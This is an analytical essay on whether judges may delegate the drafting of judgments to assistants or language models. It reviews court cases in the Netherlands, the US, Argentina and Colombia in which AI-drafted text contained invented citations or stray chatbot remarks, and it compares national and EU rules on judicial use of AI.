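In July 2014 three arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay just over 50 billion dollars to the majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. It argued, among other things, that the arbitrators had not personally done their job, because Martin Valasek, a lawyer who assisted the tribunal, had written much of the text. According to the tribunal's accounts, he billed about 3,000 hours, considerably more than any of the arbitrators.

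Russia also hired Carole Chaski, a forensic linguist. She compared the sentence structure of the awards with other writing by Valasek and the arbitrators, and attributed to Valasek 79 percent of the section on preliminary objections, 65 percent of the one on liability and 71 percent of the one on damages. The accuracy of such percentages depends on how well the method can distinguish between lawyers who write in a similar formal style and edit each other's drafts. Even exact percentages would show only who composed the sentences, not whether the arbitrators had discussed each issue and told Valasek what to write.

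The Dutch courts took much the same view. The district court annulled the awards in 2016 because it thought the tribunal had no jurisdiction, so it did not need to rule on the assistant. The Court of Appeal in The Hague reinstated them in 2020. It was willing to assume that Valasek had drafted substantial parts of them, but held that arbitrators may leave drafting to an assistant if they make the decisions themselves and take responsibility for the text. The Dutch Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in 2021 and dismissed Russia's last appeal on other grounds in October 2025.

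The standard is lenient, and the proof is somewhat circular. The courts inferred that the arbitrators had decided the case themselves largely from their signatures, which showed that they had taken responsibility for the awards. In 1936, Hughes had refused to treat the Secretary's signed statement as conclusive. But Russia had no direct evidence that Valasek had settled any issue, and if courts annulled awards whenever an assistant worked long hours, they would annul a great many.

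### Does deciding include writing?

People who object to machine drafting often rely on an argument of this form:

1. A judge must decide the case in person.
2. Writing the reasons is part of deciding.
3. So a judge must write the reasons in person.

The cases support the first step. Browning (2025), a retired Texas appeals judge, defends it for the age of AI in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, arguing that final responsibility must always stay with a human judge, who brings legal reasoning, empathy and a regard for fairness. His argument concerns who decides and who answers for the decision, but the argument above also needs the second step.

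Taken literally, the second step is hard to reconcile with the law. Appeal courts upheld the judgment in *Crinion* and part of the judgment in *Cojocaru*, although other people had written most of the words. Those courts disapproved of the copying, so the judges may have breached a duty even though the judgments survived. But law clerks openly draft many of the opinions that US judges sign, and appeal courts do not treat that as a breach. Some judges dislike the practice. Richard Posner, who sat on the federal appeals court in Chicago until 2017, wrote his own opinions and criticised judges who left the writing to clerks. Judges have a good reason to do their own writing, because they may discover that the conclusion they planned is not justified, but courts have not made it a condition of a valid judgment.

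The cases fit better with a weaker version of the second step, in which the judge must hold the reasons before issuing them. *Teskey* depends on something like this. A judge who tells a clerk the outcome and the grounds, reads the draft closely and strikes out what she does not accept has met the requirement. So has a judge who is persuaded of a better ground by the clerk's draft, if she works through it before signing. A judge who agrees with the result but signs an explanation she has not understood has decided the case, though not for the reasons she published. On this version, a judge must read, understand and accept the reasons, whoever drafted them.

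### Why a clerk's draft might differ from a program's

In *Copiar y pegar* ("Copy and paste"), Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) asks why a program's draft should be constitutionally different from a clerk's. Courts in Argentina and Colombia had based limits on AI on the right to a "natural judge", the judge whom the law designated before the events in question. One, in the Argentine city of Esquel, had annulled a conviction after finding a chatbot's remark in the text of the ruling. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that in Latin America officials called *relatores* routinely prepare rulings for judges to sign, as clerks do at the US Supreme Court, and that nobody seriously thinks this practice violates the right.

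One reply is that clerks are answerable. A clerk has a name, a supervisor and a duty of confidentiality, and faces discipline for serious misconduct. A chatbot run by an outside company has no such place in the court. Giammalva Bonfigli accepts this but doubts that it explains why a clerk's reasoning should count as the judge's own. A judge may also take an argument from a textbook or an earlier ruling, and what matters is whether she made it her own. The reply would still hold if the tools improved, because even a program that made no errors could not be disciplined. But it only gives courts a reason to control which tools their judges use and where case files go, and to hold the judge to account for the result. It does not show that a human must write the draft.

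The argument that clerks know the file is weaker than it used to be. Giammalva Bonfigli describes language models as working without access to the file and inventing information, but he calls the difference from clerks contingent, since clerks also make mistakes and a judge can check a model's output. Judges such as Rodriguez already upload the file, and a model that has processed all 300 pages may well miss less than a clerk who was short of time. A clerk who sat through the trial still knows how a witness behaved on the stand, which a transcript mostly leaves out. That advantage matters in some trials and hardly at all in an appeal on a point of law.

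A judge can also ask a clerk why the draft ignores a particular email, and the clerk can explain or admit to having missed it. Some scholars go further and say that a clerk reasons about the case while a language model only generates plausible text. Giammalva Bonfigli replies that the guarantee requires the person who signs to take responsibility for the reasoning and be able to defend it, but does not require the drafter to understand anything. He thinks a model's lack of understanding matters because it makes errors more likely and harder for the judge to notice, and that this problem should shrink as models improve.

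The reply that a judge can question a clerk is partly right. A judge can also ask a model why it wrote a paragraph, but the fluent answer is new text that may not describe what produced the paragraph. Better tools could narrow this gap, for instance by linking each sentence to the passages that support it. Clerks' explanations can be unreliable too. The losing party cannot question either the clerk or the model, because the reasoning of the 1941 *Morgan* decision protects what happens in a judge's chambers. Questioning a clerk therefore helps only if the judge does it before signing.

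The last reply is that judges actually supervise their clerks but will copy and paste from a machine. Giammalva Bonfigli calls this an empirical claim, and he is right that some judges sign clerks' drafts unread while others could check a model's draft carefully. He finds the replies stronger taken together. Appointment, supervision and discipline at least make it possible for a judge to control a clerk, and expected, while a judge's private use of a chatbot has no equivalent safeguards. He concludes that courts should build an equivalent rather than ban the tools, and he would judge a ruling by whether others can verify the judge's control.

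Better tools may weaken a judge's control over drafts, because she will probably stop reading closely if she finds no mistakes for a year. The speed of human clerks also limits how much she can delegate. With three clerks, she can sign only as many drafts as three people can write, and she usually knows which of them is careless with dates. A program could draft a ruling in every case on her list overnight, but she would still have only her working hours to read them.

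## Judgments drafted with language models and what reviewing courts did

A language model usually leaves nothing in the court file to compare with the judgment, so the first machine-drafted judgments were discovered mostly by accident. When courts in the United States, Argentina and Colombia reviewed such judgments, some asked whether the text justified the result, while others asked whether the judge had done the thinking behind the text. In one Argentine case, whether a robbery conviction stood depended on which question the court asked.

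### Invented plaintiffs in Mississippi

In 2025 Mississippi restricted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in its public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and several organisations sued, and on 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order, which suspends a measure until the court can hear fuller argument. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that eleven of the plaintiffs named in the order had never been parties to the case, and that two of the defendants were officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. The order also attributed four phrases to the new law, among them "critical race theory", that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who, as an appeal judge later put it, "may not even exist".

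The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate took the order off the public docket, replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and called the mistakes "clerical". He refused to restore the original. In October, Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him what part AI had played. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information from the docket, and that someone had then posted an early draft before it went through his chambers' usual checks. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning. He also said he now required a second clerk to review every draft, and staff to attach a printout of each cited case.

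Wingate explained the errors as the result of a missing staff review, but he did not say whether he had read the draft himself before it went out. That fact matters most under the rule of personal exercise. Comparing the order with the complaint would have exposed the invented plaintiffs in a few minutes.

According to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, the corrected version still cited a decision that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Robinson notes that the news outlet Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025.

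Wingate then granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues, and the case went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. News From The States reports that in August 2026 the court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another trial judge should take over. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that at the hearing one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. The text of Wingate's orders could not answer that question, because it was about his thinking.

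The panel ruled on 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. It cancelled the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". It relied on the fabrications and on what Smith considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The fabrications that Robinson and Arrington list were in the restraining order and its replacement, while the appeal concerned the later injunction. They therefore probably counted for more in the decision to change the judge than in the decision to cancel the injunction. Smith also spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which disposed of the appeal.

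Fifth Circuit judges use two tests to decide whether to reassign a case to another trial judge. Under the stricter one, they consider whether the original judge would find it hard to set aside views that the appeal court has rejected, whether reassignment would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the duplicated work would outweigh that gain. Under the looser one, they consider whether an objective observer might reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality. The panel found that the case met both. Neither test requires a finding on who, or what, wrote an order, and the panel took the history from Wingate's letter. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law, apparently to satisfy a policy agenda.

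Mississippi can enforce the law again while the lawsuit continues, so much of the harm from the order fell on the plaintiffs, who had not written it. They can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. The panel imposed no sanction on Wingate, and Robinson contrasts this with the fines and bar referrals that lawyers risk when they file invented citations. The contrast is fair, though an appeal panel ordinarily corrects orders, and complaints about a federal judge's conduct go through a separate procedure.

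### An opinion withdrawn in New Jersey

Three weeks before Wingate's order, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. A lawyer for the company then wrote to him about errors in the opinion. According to Grassley (2025), the opinion credited the defendants with statements they said they had never made, attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cited cases.

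Neals withdrew the opinion. Neals (2025) explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both the law school and his chambers. He had given the chambers rule only orally, and has since put it in writing. Here too, staff had issued an early draft by mistake. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he filed a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the suit.

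No higher court reviewed the withdrawn opinion, so its only test was whether opposing counsel would check the quotations. Neals's corrected opinion reached the same result, perhaps because the false material was peripheral to the legal argument, or perhaps because he had already published a conclusion and looked for better support for it. The Canadian judges in *Teskey* worried about the second possibility, but the worry is weaker here because Neals corrected his opinion within two months and the company could contest the new reasons like any others.

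Neals and Wingate wrote their letters a day apart to the same official at the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), who passed them to Grassley. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The judges may well have shared advice on the wording. The letters are good evidence of what the judges were willing to acknowledge, but weaker evidence of how closely either had followed the drafting.

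### A stray line in an Argentine conviction

On 17 November 2023 a man broke into a flat in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut. Police identified Raúl Payalef from neighbours' security footage, and an expert compared the footage with photographs of him, his clothes and his car. In June 2025 Judge Carlos Richeri, sitting alone, convicted him of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The defence appealed, arguing among other things that the police had not properly documented how they collected the footage, and that the expert's report bore a different date from the one notified to the defence.

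Richeri had dealt with both objections in point IV of his judgment. Just above it, the appeal judges found a sentence in Spanish that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". Neither side had raised the use of AI, but on 15 October 2025 the chamber annulled the conviction and the trial on its own initiative, ordered a new trial before another judge, and referred Richeri's conduct to the province's high court.

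In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), Judge Carina Estefanía, who voted first, reasoned that the model had worked on a central question, the validity of the prosecution's two main pieces of evidence. In her view, Richeri had at the very least not supervised the text properly, because he signed it with the assistant's remark still in it. The passage also contained people's names, which suggested to her that he had broken the province's rules on protecting personal data.

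Estefanía also noted that the judgment did not mention AI, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could tell what Richeri had asked the AI for or trace how he had reasoned. The province's procedure code forbids judges to delegate their functions improperly. She found it probable that he had delegated the decision, and held that this, with the other defects, required the court to annul the judgment. She remarked that without the stray sentence the chamber would never have found out about the AI.

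The inference from the stray sentence to delegation is the weakest part of the argument. "Re-edited" suggests that Richeri asked the program to revise an existing text and remove the citations, which is editing. The existing text may also have come from a model, but Estefanía acknowledged that the chamber did not know what he had asked. Richeri also wrote that he had accepted the evidence for the evaluation set out on the following pages. Estefanía saw this as a sign of muddled reasoning, as if he had weighed the evidence before ruling on its validity, but it may show only that he wrote point IV last. Under the *Cojocaru* standard, this evidence of delegation would probably be insufficient.

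The sentence is much better evidence that Richeri failed to check the judgment than that he failed to decide the case himself. A judge who had read the page before signing it would almost certainly have deleted the sentence. If Richeri had been under a duty of personal certification, as American lawyers are when they sign court papers, he would plainly have breached it. The chamber treated his failure to check as a sign that he had broken the stricter rule that a judge must decide in person.

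### The high court's answer

Two prosecutors took the case to Chubut's high court, which reversed the annulment on 13 March 2026. Its ruling, Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, starts from the province's procedure code, which lets a court annul a judgment only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or concretely harmed a party. The chamber had relied on the high court's own rules on judges' use of AI. The high court held that those rules bind judges as a professional duty, but that breaking them does not by itself void a judgment.

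The court also treated consulting books, precedents, colleagues or software as part of a judge's deliberation, which is secret under the code. It said an appeal court reviews whether the judge's stated reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent with the rest of the decision. A judge must give reasons that others can check, but need not list the tools used to reach them. On this view, the fact that nobody could reconstruct how Richeri had written point IV did not prove that a program had replaced his judgment or that Payalef had suffered any harm.

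Justice Frankfurter took much the same position in the last *Morgan* case, while the Esquel chamber was closer to Hughes in the first.

Payalef had asked for an acquittal and argued that nothing connected him to the robbery. The chamber annulled the judgment without deciding that point. The high court sent the case back to a new panel with instructions to decide the objections he had actually raised. The high court had a good practical argument on its side, since a defendant with a strong appeal may be better off having it decided than facing a second trial on the same evidence.

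But the requirement of harm is close to circular when the complaint is that the judge did not think. The defendant must show that the use of a model harmed him, and the best evidence of that is in a deliberation that the court has declared secret. The high court also insisted that human control over AI must be "real, critical and prior" to the ruling, but under its approach no party to an appeal can test whether it was. Giammalva Bonfigli, who added a note on the reversal to his article, thinks it is still an open question how to verify control.

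Discipline is the other route. The reversal did not cancel the referral of Richeri's conduct, and La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) reported that he would face an investigation. A disciplinary body can ask a judge what he typed into a chatbot without putting the judgment at risk, but this does not help the person he convicted.

### Sources that nobody could find

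In another Argentine case, an appeal court annulled a decision on the basis of its reasons alone. A family court in Olavarría, in the province of Buenos Aires, had refused an official curator's request to set fees in proceedings about a person's legal capacity. The decision relied on scholarly works and earlier judgments that the appeal court, in the nearby city of Azul, could not find through the departmental library or by asking the family court.

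Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI* reports that the judges inferred careless use of AI, but they did not need that inference to annul the decision. The missing sources were an essential part of the argument, so the decision lacked the legal grounds that a court must give. The result would have been the same if a clerk had invented the references. The annulment also fits the high court's approach in Chubut, because a judgment that depends on authorities nobody can find fails a review confined to its stated reasons.

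The test is whether the material was false and whether the conclusion depended on it. Neals's corrected opinion suggests that his conclusion did not. Dependence is hard to judge when a decision rests on several grounds and only one is invented, because an appeal court can see which grounds are sound on paper but not which one persuaded the judge.

### When the judge asked the chatbot

Colombian judges have twice examined how a judgment was drafted. In the first case, the mother of a boy with autism wanted his health insurer to stop charging her a share of the cost of his therapies. She lost at first instance, but the appeal judge ruled in her favour. He included in his judgment the questions he had asked ChatGPT about the rights of autistic children in the health system, along with its answers. The Constitutional Court chose the case for review because he had included them.

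In ruling T-323 of August 2024, the Court held that a decision would be invalid if no human judge had assessed the case and determined the outcome. It called the judge, who testified that he had already decided when he consulted ChatGPT and had used it as one more working tool. Giammalva Bonfigli recounts that the Court accepted this and found no delegation.

He objects that nobody can check the order of events. A judge who knows that the test is "decide first, consult afterwards" can always claim to have done so. Hughes distrusted the Secretary's signed statement for the same reason. The judge published the questions and answers voluntarily, which is some evidence of good faith but little evidence of when he made his decision. The mother and the insurer could at least see which statements came from the program.

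The Colombian test is also hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons. If a judge consults a model only after deciding, its answers cannot have helped the judge decide. They only add support, and they raise the suspicion that counted against the judge in *Teskey*. Whether that matters depends on what the judge had worked out beforehand, as it did in *Anderson*.

*VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a UK tax dispute, shows that the question is easier when a judge makes modest use of AI and describes it. Christopher McNall, a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, had to decide from written arguments whether one side should hand over documents, and there was no witness whose honesty he had to judge. His decision explained that he had used the judiciary's version of Microsoft Copilot to summarise the material, had treated the summaries as first drafts and checked them, and had not used AI for legal research.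 Readers have to trust that he checked the summaries, but because he identified the task, a party who thought a summary had left something out could look for the omission in the decision.

The second Colombian case came before the country's Supreme Court in 2026. During a criminal trial, the trial court uploaded a file that looked like a finished verdict. It contained transcribed testimony, legal analysis, conclusions about the defendant's guilt and a signature. The defence asked for the judge's removal, arguing that he had prejudged the case. The trial court replied that someone had uploaded the file by mistake and that it was not the final decision.

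El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the Supreme Court found passages showing the use of generative AI to structure the analysis of the evidence, and warned that such tools cannot take over a judge's functions. The Supreme Court removed the trial court from the case because the existence of the file raised reasonable doubts about the trial court's neutrality. The steps already taken in the trial remained valid, and a different judge continued the case.

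Prejudgment was the decisive problem, and a file written by hand would have raised the same doubt. AI made the problem worse in one respect, because a judge can now have a program turn half the testimony into a complete draft verdict in an afternoon. Such drafts are therefore likely to exist in many more cases, including those where the judge regards the draft as a convenience and expects to revise it.

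### What each kind of review misses

| Case | What the model did, as far as anyone knows | How it came out | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wingate's order, Fifth Circuit (2026) | Gathered docket information for a draft | Opposing lawyers found invented parties | Reasons, then appearance of impartiality | Injunction cancelled, new judge |
| Neals's opinion (2025) | Legal research | Opposing lawyer checked quotations | None by a higher court | Judge withdrew it, same result again |
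| Payalef, Esquel chamber (2025) | Re-edited the ruling on evidence | Chatbot's remark left in the text | Process | Conviction and trial annulled |
| Payalef, Chubut high court (2026) | Same | Same | Reasons | Annulment reversed, appeal to go ahead |
| Olavarría family court, Azul appeal court | Probably supplied sources | Appeal judges looked them up | Reasons | Decision annulled |
| Colombia, T-323 (2024) | Answered legal questions | Judge published the exchange | Process: when the judge decided | No delegation found |
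| Colombian Supreme Court (2026) | Structured the analysis of evidence | Draft verdict uploaded early | Appearance of impartiality | New judge, trial steps kept |

All of these cases came to light through a mistake or because the judge disclosed the use of a language model. None involved a judgment that was accurate and well argued but that the judge who signed it had not read. The reported cases cannot show how common such judgments are, because neither kind of review would detect them.

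Review of the reasons protects judges from speculation about their working habits, applies equally to clerks, copied submissions and software, and gives the losing side something definite to argue about. It dealt easily with the Olavarría decision. The Mississippi ruling with invented plaintiffs would have failed such a review in any country, whichever program the clerk had used.

When a court reviews a judgment by its text, it infers from a good text that the judge thought about the case. That inference becomes less safe as language models improve. A model that never invents a citation will produce judgments that pass this kind of review almost every time, whether or not a judge has read them.

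The *Cousins* citation survived a correction by a court that already knew its first version was unreliable. An invented case is about the easiest error to find, because a search can expose it in a minute. Noticing that a draft misdescribes a real case or omits an important email requires someone who knows the file.

Courts enforcing a duty of personal exercise are right to review how a judgment was made, but they have poor evidence. The Esquel test depends on traces left in the text. Giammalva Bonfigli criticises it for catching carelessness, since a more careful judge could have delegated the whole decision, deleted the chatbot's remark and escaped notice. The test can also condemn a judge who did not delegate. Under the chamber's reasoning, a judge who worked through every objection alone, then used a program to polish one section and left a line of its output in the text, would have had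 the judgment set aside.

The Esquel chamber annulled Richeri's judgment even though it was prepared to accept that the judgment might look adequately reasoned. The Colombian judge had used the program on the central legal question, but he would have done better before that chamber than Richeri did because he had left the kind of record whose absence troubled Estefanía. Wingate might have had more difficulty under a process test than under the one he faced, because the court would have had to ask whether he read the draft.

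The two rulings that replaced the judge rest on a third ground, the appearance of impartiality. This ground requires less proof than a finding of delegation, because reasonable doubt about the judge's neutrality can be enough. Replacing the judge also burdens the parties less than an annulment, and the Colombian court preserved the trial steps already completed. But the ground was designed for bias, which is a different fault from haste or too much trust in a draft. A judge who relies on a model in every case does not favour any particular party by doing so.

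Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who has described his methods in the press, drew milder suspicion. In February 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel decided *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, an appeal from one of his election-law rulings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes Judge Edith Jones on an interview in which he had discussed using AI in a Texas election case. She wrote that it was uncertain whether this was that case, and added that the public must not perceive federal judges as outsourcing their judgment to AI tools. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined her opinion, and eight months later he joined Smith's in the Mississippi case.

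The panel did not find that Rodriguez had used AI in the case before it. Legal Tech Monitor's *A curious footnote misses the point on judicial use of AI* (2026) objects that the article Jones cited shows Rodriguez using AI wisely and responsibly. He drew the comment only because he had spoken openly about that use in interviews.

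## Where court rules draw the line for judges

The appeal judges who commented on Rodriguez's interviews did not accuse him of breaking a rule, and there may not have been one that applied. Rodriguez says in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. Some state and foreign courts have issued common rules since 2024. All of these rules leave the decision to the judge, and most let a program search or summarise a case file if the judge checks the result. They differ mainly on whether a judge who has already decided may have a model write the reasons.

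### Which rules bind

In October 2025, New York's state court system issued an AI policy that binds every judge and employee. Lebovits (2026), a judge bound by the policy, explains it in *AI and the Courts*. Judges must complete training before they use generative AI, and may use only tools that the court system's technology division has approved. They must also confirm the output of the main approved tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, through research that does not involve AI. The division has removed ChatGPT from its approved list and blocked it on court devices.

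Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice, issued in March 2025, is also binding. It applies to every Brazilian court except the Supreme Federal Court, over which the council has no authority.

Elsewhere, the wording of court rules is often stricter than their legal force. Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), which announced the joint guidelines of Quebec's courts on 4 September 2026, presents them as recommendations, but the guidelines themselves say that judges must not use AI to formulate the reasons for a decision. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) also uses "must not", although it is labelled as guidelines and mentions no penalty. A judge who ignored either text would probably answer to a chief justice or a disciplinary body. The losing party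 might gain nothing from the breach, since Chubut's high court held that a breach of its own AI rules does not by itself void a judgment.

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, published *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024). The guidelines are also advisory, though eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the principles shape how their judges use AI (*How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*).

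The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of 31 July 2025 is weaker still. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described it to the Senate as "general, non-technical suggestions" for use until permanent policy was ready. It cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, recommends extreme caution on novel legal questions, and encourages courts to define locally which tasks AI may perform. No permanent national policy appears to have replaced it. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* reports that misuse of AI was still among the most discussed topics when judiciary leaders met in September 2026.

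Some state rules leave out adjudication, the hardest part. The model policy that California's task force planned in April 2025 would cover judges only in tasks outside their adjudicative role, according to California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025).

### Finding, summarising and editing

The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* makes the most careful attempt to separate help from judgment, by distinguishing descriptive selection from normative selection. A model may report what someone said or wrote, and in what order, because the judge can check each item against the source, but only the judge may determine what is relevant, decisive or credible.

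Applied to the 300-page dismissal file, this would probably let the judge ask for every email that mentions the manager's age. Asking for every remark that suggests age bias would be more doubtful, because the model would have to interpret the remarks. She could also ask for a timeline of events she had already identified, or a strictly descriptive summary of a deposition. The distinction is useful but one of degree, because a two-page summary of a 90-page deposition leaves out most of what the witness said and so involves some view of what matters. The chief justices therefore require the judge to go back to her notes, the recording or the transcript.

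The permission is much narrower in practice. Quebec's courts have no approved AI tool of their own, although the Superior Court has run a pilot with volunteer judges. The guidelines therefore advise judges not to give a tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case, or confidential or identifiable data. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. A judge may have a model correct or translate text she has written, but not a draft judgment. That exclusion seems to rest more on the secrecy of deliberations than on concern about language editing, so it could be relaxed if the courts acquired a secure tool.

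Felsky and Eltis are more permissive about editing. They don't count an assistant's proofreading or the use of a grammar checker as judicial decision-making, but they warn against uploading a draft judgment to a free editing site. Victoria's judges may use AI for proofreading.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, but says judges must always read the underlying documents. Taken literally, this removes much of the time saving that attracts judges to summaries, though a summary can still help them find their way around a long file. Victoria's guidelines similarly permit summaries and chronologies, provided they do not replace reading or hearing the evidence where the decision calls for it.

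Courts disagree more about legal research. Victoria allows AI as an aid to it. The English guidance advises judges against using AI to find new information they cannot verify, but accepts it as a reminder of material they would recognise. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the judiciary's position statement of October 2026 also restricts judges to approved tools, which must have web access disabled. The older guidance, which is still current, explains how to switch off the chat history in public chatbots. Judges should probably follow the newer restriction.

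### Who may draft the reasons

Quebec's chief justices advise judges not to use generative AI to write any part of the analysis, justification or orders in a decision. They say a judge may use generated text as a basis for the descriptive part, such as the procedural history, if she verifies all of it and adopts it as her own. According to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026), US federal judges have been exploring the same use, as well as drafting jury instructions and questions for hearings.

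Victoria's 2026 guidelines do not mention drafting reasons. They omit an earlier text's statement, quoted in TheLawyerMag's *The courts warned lawyers and non-lawyers about the inaccuracies of information*, that AI was not used to prepare reasons "because it does not engage in a reasoning process". The 2026 guidelines bar generative AI from "judicial decision-making", and a judge could argue that this phrase does not cover writing up a finished decision. But proofreading is the only writing task on the list of permitted uses, which suggests that using AI to write up a decision is not allowed.

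The English position is also incomplete. The 2025 guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That describes the chatbots of the time, so it is not a lasting reason to keep models out of drafting. The 2026 statement is stricter in principle. Scottish Legal News reports, in *England*, that it prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. Whether a model displaces a judge's reasoning when it drafts from her notes depends on how full the notes are.

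Brazil's resolution sorts uses of AI by risk. Its annex classes producing supporting text for a judicial act as low-risk, provided that the judge supervises the work, settles the final version and gives the instructions, particularly on preliminary objections and the merits. Using a system to conclude how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk and requires audits and continuous monitoring. The resolution forbids judges to use generative AI as an autonomous decision-maker, but it allows some tools that suggest an answer.

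Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, has published the most detailed procedure for supervised drafting, *AI in Chambers* (2025). He stresses that its ten phases are one judge's guide, not official policy. The judge first reads the filings and the record, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the review, all without AI. A model then writes a neutral memo that summarises the arguments without reaching a conclusion. Next the judge tests the model by asking for the strongest argument for the lower court's ruling, then for the best counterargument, and records any mistakes.

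The model drafts a ruling only after the court has set its position. The sample instruction states the result and leaves a blank for the judge's reasons. After repeated revision, the model checks the draft for doubtful claims. A person then verifies every factual claim against the record and checks the citations. Schlegel thinks the method works best for narrow motions. He warns that some commercial tools may struggle with large records, and that judges should not rely on a model to interpret controlling precedent.

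The procedure starts with a human review, but the model generates arguments for both sides in the third phase, and the guide first mentions a set position in the fifth. A judge who was undecided after reading the file could form her view partly from those arguments. Writing down a provisional conclusion at the end of the first phase would reduce that risk.

The table shows how each text treats the five kinds of help. "Not named" means that the text does not expressly permit or bar the task.

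| Rules | Force | Finding material | Summarising | Editing own text | Drafting the reasons | Proposing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec courts (2026) | Recommendations | Allowed within a document the judge supplies | Allowed if strictly descriptive | Allowed, except draft judgments | Barred, apart from descriptive parts | Barred |
| Canadian Judicial Council (2024) | Advice | Allowed with caution | Not named | Allowed with caution | Not named | Barred |
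| Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) | Guidelines in mandatory wording | Allowed | Allowed | Proofreading allowed | Not named | Barred |
| England and Wales (2025 and 2026) | Guidance, plus a restriction to approved tools | Legal research discouraged | Allowed, but judge must read the originals | Not named | Not named, but AI may not displace reasoning | Barred |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 (2025) | Binding | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed on the judge's instructions | High-risk, and never autonomous |
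| US federal interim guidance (2025) | Suggestions | Left to local courts | Left to local courts | Left to local courts | Left to local courts | Discouraged |
| New York (2025) | Binding | Allowed with independent checks | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, as Lebovits reads the rules | Barred |
| Schlegel (2025) | One judge's guide | Allowed after the judge's own review | Allowed after the judge's own review | Allowed | Allowed once the position is set | Barred |

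### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply or use them, not how judges write judgments. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. High-risk systems are legal, but suppliers must manage their risks, document them, build in logging and design them so that people can oversee them. Courts that use such a system must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires that those people be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

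Recital 61 explains the classification. AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The recital also excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, from the high-risk category. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

Article 6 also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment or improves the result of a completed human activity. A tool that polishes the language of a judge's finished text would probably qualify, and one that only indexes and searches a case file might. The case for exempting a tool that writes up decisions is weak if the judge supplied only a result, because the model must then apply the law to the facts to produce the reasons,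 which is close to the wording of Annex III. A supplier could still argue that the tool improves completed human work, since the judge has already decided.

General chatbots are hard to classify under this scheme because the high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, and ChatGPT's maker did not design it for courts. Under Article 25, however, an organisation that changes a general system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A court that officially set up a chatbot to analyse cases could therefore be regulated as a supplier. The consequences are less clear when one judge does so privately.

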